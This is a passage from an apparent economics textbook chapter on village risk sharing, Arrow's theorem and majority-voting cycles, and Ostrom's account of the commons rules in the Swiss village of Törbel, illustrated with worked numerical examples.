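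These results depend on how economists measure consumption. Martin Ravallion and Shubham Chaudhuri used a different method on the same survey and found a much stronger link between consumption and income. Townsend replied that their method starts from the family's own crop output, so it would tend to show such a link anyway. Landless households were also more likely to drop out of the survey. If some of them left the village because nobody helped them after a bad year, the test missed failures it was designed to detect. The ten years also contained no major drought, although severe ones occurred just before and just after.

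### Village or caste

The standard test assumes that all families are equally willing to bear risk. *Testing Efficient Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences* (Mazzocco and Saini, 2008), a draft of an article published in 2012, shows that this assumption matters because families who share risk efficiently pool their incomes, but those more willing to bear risk also take on more of the risk that remains.

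Suppose Sita is three times as tolerant of risk as Tara, and their combined harvest rises by 40. With exponential utility functions, a standard choice in this work, the efficient division gives Sita 30 of the increase and Tara 10. Sita plants riskier crops, so her own harvest rose by 35 and Tara's by only 5. If they follow the efficient division, they share risk perfectly. But an economist who assumes identical tastes would conclude that each woman keeps two-thirds of her own gains, because Sita's harvest rose by 30 more than Tara's and her consumption rose by 20 more.

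Mazzocco and Saini developed a test that allows tastes to differ. If two households share risk efficiently, each one's spending must rise whenever their combined spending rises, whatever their attitudes to risk. Using the ICRISAT data, they strongly rejected the idea that everyone had the same tastes. Both the old test and the new one rejected efficient sharing across whole villages, but only the old test rejected it within castes. They concluded that the caste is the group that shares risk in rural India, and reported that loans and gifts within the caste were an important part of this.

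The contrast between the two tests rested partly on mistakes. Shrinivas and Fafchamps (2018), in *Testing Efficient Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences: Comment*, found that a column in the published article gave the effect of village spending but was labelled as the effect of a household's own non-labour income. For Aurepalle, the table showed 0.261 instead of the correct 0.017. The caste tests also mistakenly used average spending in the village instead of the caste. Mazzocco and Saini acknowledged both errors in an erratum.

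| Standard test, assuming identical tastes | Villages where it rejects efficient sharing | Castes where it rejects efficient sharing |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3 of 3 | 13 of 13 |
| With the right labels | 3 of 3 | 7 of 13 |
| With caste averages as well | 3 of 3 | 5 of 13 |
| After allowing for the number of tests | 2 of 3 | 1 of 13 |

The last correction is needed because 13 independent tests at the 10 per cent level have a 75 per cent chance of producing at least one false rejection. After Shrinivas and Fafchamps made all the corrections, the old test gave much the same result as the new one, so differences in taste matter less than the article suggested.

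They still found that most castes passed and most villages failed. But this is weaker evidence for sharing within castes than it sounds, because a small group can pass for lack of data. In the corrected results, one caste in Aurepalle passed with an income effect of 0.025, while the whole village failed with a smaller effect of 0.017 because its estimate was about five times as precise. All these effects are tiny, at one or two rupees in every hundred.

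The same two economists later studied 1,296 households in 30 Indian villages between 2010 and 2015. In *Intertemporal Risk Pooling in Village Economies* (2025), they again narrowly reject perfect sharing. A household's consumption changed by about 77 rupees when average consumption in the village changed by 100 rupees, but by only about 2 rupees when the household's own cash-in-hand (income plus savings it could easily spend) changed by 100 rupees.

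This time, sharing was weaker within sub-castes than across the whole village. The paper suggests that sub-castes were no longer the main group for pooling risk. Alternatively, the earlier evidence for castes may never have been strong. Many sub-castes had only a few households in the survey, which makes their averages unreliable and could explain some of the difference. Either way, the newer data give little reason to prefer the caste to the village as the unit of analysis.

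A village can also pass the test without anyone intending to share. *Intertemporal Risk Pooling in Village Economies* borrows an example from Thomas Sargent about an island where people live on bananas from their own trees. Anyone with a poor crop buys bananas with saved cash, and anyone with a good crop sells some and saves the money. If they all have enough cash, their consumption follows the island's total harvest, even though each person is looking after only themselves. The Indian villages used savings somewhat like this, drawing mostly on financial assets and jewellery when village income fell.

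### People who gain from risk

In *Heterogeneity and risk sharing in village economies*, Chiappori, Samphantharak and colleagues (2014) used 84 months of data from Thailand to measure how much families differ in risk tolerance. If a village shares risk efficiently, two families' consumption, after removing trends and seasonal habits, moves together only because both follow the village total. The more risk a family tolerates, the more closely its consumption follows that total. On a suitable scale, the covariance between two families' consumption (the average product of their ups and downs) equals the product of their risk tolerances.

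Suppose this covariance is 2 for Ravi and Sita, 1 for Ravi and Tara, and 0.5 for Sita and Tara. The square of Ravi's tolerance is (2 × 1)/0.5 = 4, so his tolerance is 2, Sita's is 1 and Tara's is 0.5. Only the ratios are meaningful, because making everyone twice as cautious wouldn't change the efficient division.

Chiappori and colleagues found large differences in risk tolerance within villages, unrelated to wealth. Allowing for these differences, they could not reject full risk sharing. The test is partly circular, because it uses estimates of tolerance that already assume full sharing. The researchers calculate that this problem is limited, since at least 91 per cent of each estimate would still reflect the family's own tolerance if Thai villagers shared risk at least as well as American households do.

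They then asked what would happen if all village-wide risk disappeared. This risk was considerable: average consumption in a village had a monthly standard deviation of about 13 per cent. The average household would have paid to be rid of it, but the most risk-tolerant households would have lost the equivalent of several per cent of their consumption, because their neighbours were in effect paying them to bear the risk. Insuring a whole village against drought could therefore harm the families who had been acting as its insurers, even if the village shares risk efficiently.

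### Which group, how well and how fairly

People who say a community "looks after its own" may mean that a particular group shares, that it shares efficiently, or that its members get fair shares. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

Suppose four landowning families of one caste pool their harvests perfectly, and two labouring families of another caste pool their wages perfectly, but the castes share nothing with each other. Each caste passes the test, but the village as a whole fails, because the labourers go hungry in years when the landowners have grain to spare, and both castes could gain by insuring each other.

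Even if all six families share efficiently, the test can't show whether the labourers get a third of the food or a thirtieth, because the weights cancel out before the economist estimates anything. A family that always gets very little is still perfectly insured if its portion rises and falls with the village's total.

Economists can examine which household characteristics are associated with higher weights. Townsend found that richer households had persistently higher consumption in all three villages, and that wealth explained between 24 and 48 per cent of the variation in these persistent differences. The link was not statistically significant when he counted only grain. *Intertemporal Risk Pooling in Village Economies* reports that about 88 per cent of households in the newer Indian data had an estimated weight below an equal share. This figure probably exaggerates the inequality, because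 the formula for the weights involves an exponential, which turns modest errors in the data into a few enormous weights and pushes all the other households below the average.

A village whose weights follow wealth resembles a climate model with Negishi weights. The λs describe who gets what, as a couple's bargaining weights do, but they don't justify it.

### A vote that goes in circles

The villagers could try to settle such questions by voting. Suppose the village can afford a well, a road or a school, and Ravi, Sita and Tara rank them as follows.

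| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi | Well | Road | School |
| Sita | Road | School | Well |
| Tara | School | Well | Road |

Ravi and Tara prefer the well to the road, Ravi and Sita prefer the road to the school, and Sita and Tara prefer the school to the well. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

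A village meeting would still reach a decision, but the decision would depend on the order of the votes. If the villagers first choose between the well and the road, the well wins and then loses to the school. If they start with the road and the school, the road wins and then loses to the well. Whichever project enters last wins, so a headman who sets the agenda can secure any of the three.

Cycles needn't be common. If all rankings are equally likely, three voters choosing among three options produce a cycle about 5.6 per cent of the time. But modelling the village as having one ranking requires that ranking to exist every time.

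### Arrow's theorem

Changing the voting rule would not solve the problem, because by Arrow's theorem any rule for ranking three or more options must break at least one of these conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted preferences | The rule works whatever rankings people have | Majority voting that allows only certain rankings |
| A consistent result | The village's ranking covers every option and has no cycles | Majority voting on each pair |
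| Unanimity | If everyone prefers the well to the road, so does the village | A ranking fixed by custom |
| Independence | The village's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | Awarding points for each place |
| No dictator | There is nobody whose preferences always prevail | Doing what the headman wants |

Independence is the least obvious condition. Suppose five villagers each give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three of them rank the well first, the road second and the school third. The other two rank the road first, the school second and the well third. The road wins with 7 points to the well's 6. If those two villagers then decide that the school is worse than the well, the well wins by 8 points to 7. The village now ranks the well above the road, although no villager has changed how they rank those two. This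 also gives people a reason to misreport how they feel about the school.

In the proof of the theorem, a group is called decisive if the village adopts any preference that all the group's members share. The unanimity condition makes the whole village decisive. Arrow's argument uses Condorcet's circle to show that any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single decisive person.

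Suppose Ravi and Sita together are decisive, and the three villagers have the rankings in the first table. Ravi and Sita both prefer the road to the school, so the village must too. If the village also prefers the road to the well, Sita gets her way against both of the others. If it doesn't, it ranks the well at least as high as the road, and therefore above the school, so Ravi gets his way against both of the others. By independence, whoever gets their way here does so whenever the three villagers divide the same way over those two options. Similar reasoning then extends this person's power to every pair of options, making them a dictator.

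Arrow's theorem shows that we can't count on a village's decisions to reveal one consistent ranking that comes from its members' rankings alone. Neither this theorem nor List and Pettit's theorem about group judgements shows that groups can't make decisions.

### Ways around the theorem

The villagers could use more information than rankings. Suppose we can measure how much each project would benefit each person on a common scale.

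| | Well | Road | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Sita | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Tara | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 7 | 10 |

The totals give a consistent ranking, with the well first. But if we have underestimated Sita's benefits and should triple them, the totals become 15, 17 and 18, and the school comes first. Adding up benefits avoids the circle only because somebody has already judged how Sita's gains compare with Ravi's. A planner who maximises a sum with fixed λs avoids Arrow's problem in the same way.

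Limiting the kinds of disagreement also works. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting has no cycles if the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, in either direction, though there can be ties with an even number of voters. If Ravi wants to spend 10 on the well, Sita 20 and Tara 40, then 20 beats any other amount, because Ravi and Sita will vote against anything higher, and Sita and Tara against anything lower.

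This doesn't help decide how to share the harvest. Suppose the three families vote on how to divide 100 sacks of grain, and each wants as much as possible. A proposal to give Ravi and Sita 50 each loses to one that gives Ravi 60 and Tara 40. That one loses to a proposal to give Sita and Tara 50 each. For any division, two of the families can find another that they both prefer, so the cycle never ends. Majority voting therefore can't determine the λs unless the villagers care about something besides their own portions, such as fairness.

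Discussion may change what people care about, or at least how they see the choice. In 2013, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean reported that people's rankings moved closer to Black's pattern after organised discussions, especially on subjects that had received little public attention. People agreed more about what they were disagreeing over, though not generally about what to do. This shift in rankings makes cycles less likely but doesn't rule them out. Discussion may also favour confident speakers.

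### Rules for a Swiss pasture

Some of what a community cares about isn't a ranking of outcomes. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described the Swiss village of Törbel, drawing on research by the anthropologist Robert Netting. Its families owned their own fields but shared a high summer pasture. A rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows there than they could feed over the winter.

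To see why a shared pasture needs a rule, suppose nine families use it and each cow yields 100 − N, where N is the total number of cows. The total yield, N(100 − N), peaks at 2,500 with 50 cows. But if eight families keep ten cows each, the ninth also does best with ten, because it gets the whole yield of its own cows and bears only part of the damage to the grass. The families end up with 90 cows and a total yield of 900. Garrett Hardin called this "the tragedy of the commons" in 1968, and many readers concluded that only private ownership or government control could prevent it.

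Ostrom showed that some communities had managed shared land and water for centuries without either. In Törbel, a local official fined people who sent too many cows to the shared pasture and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to check. Owners also had to help maintain the paths and huts, in proportion to the number of cows they sent.

From cases like this, Ostrom drew eight features of commons that last:

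- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most users can help change the rules.
- Monitors answer to the users.
- Penalties start small.
- Disputes are cheap to settle.
- Governments respect the users' right to organise.
- Large systems have several levels of organisation.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found that the evidence mostly supported these principles.

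An economist could treat the winter rule as a simple way to maximise the yield. If the village's hay can feed about 50 cows, the rule limits the herd to roughly the best size, and neighbours can check it by counting cows and looking in barns. This may well explain why the rule lasted. But the rule stays the same even when the grass is unusually good and ten more cows would do no harm. A farmer who sends extra cows that summer still owes a fine, and his neighbours may feel wronged even though they have lost nothing. To represent this, a modeller has to make the rule a constraint, as with rights in an energy plan.

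The obligation also depends on what others do. Ostrom argued that people will often commit to a rule as long as most of their neighbours keep it too. Such a person may keep the rule even when they could get away with breaking it, so they aren't simply maximising their own yield. They aren't simply maximising the village's yield either, because that might sometimes call for holding back while others cheat.

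Rules can last without being fair. The winter rule gave more grazing to families who owned more hay meadows, and regulations from 1483 barred outsiders who bought land in Törbel from using the common pasture. Ostrom chose many of her cases because they had survived for a long time, so they are better evidence about stability than about fairness.

For firewood and timber, by contrast, village officials marked the trees that people could cut, and groups of households drew lots for them. The villagers may value the equal chance, as with the coin toss for Diamond's clinic bed, even though the draw produces no more wood.
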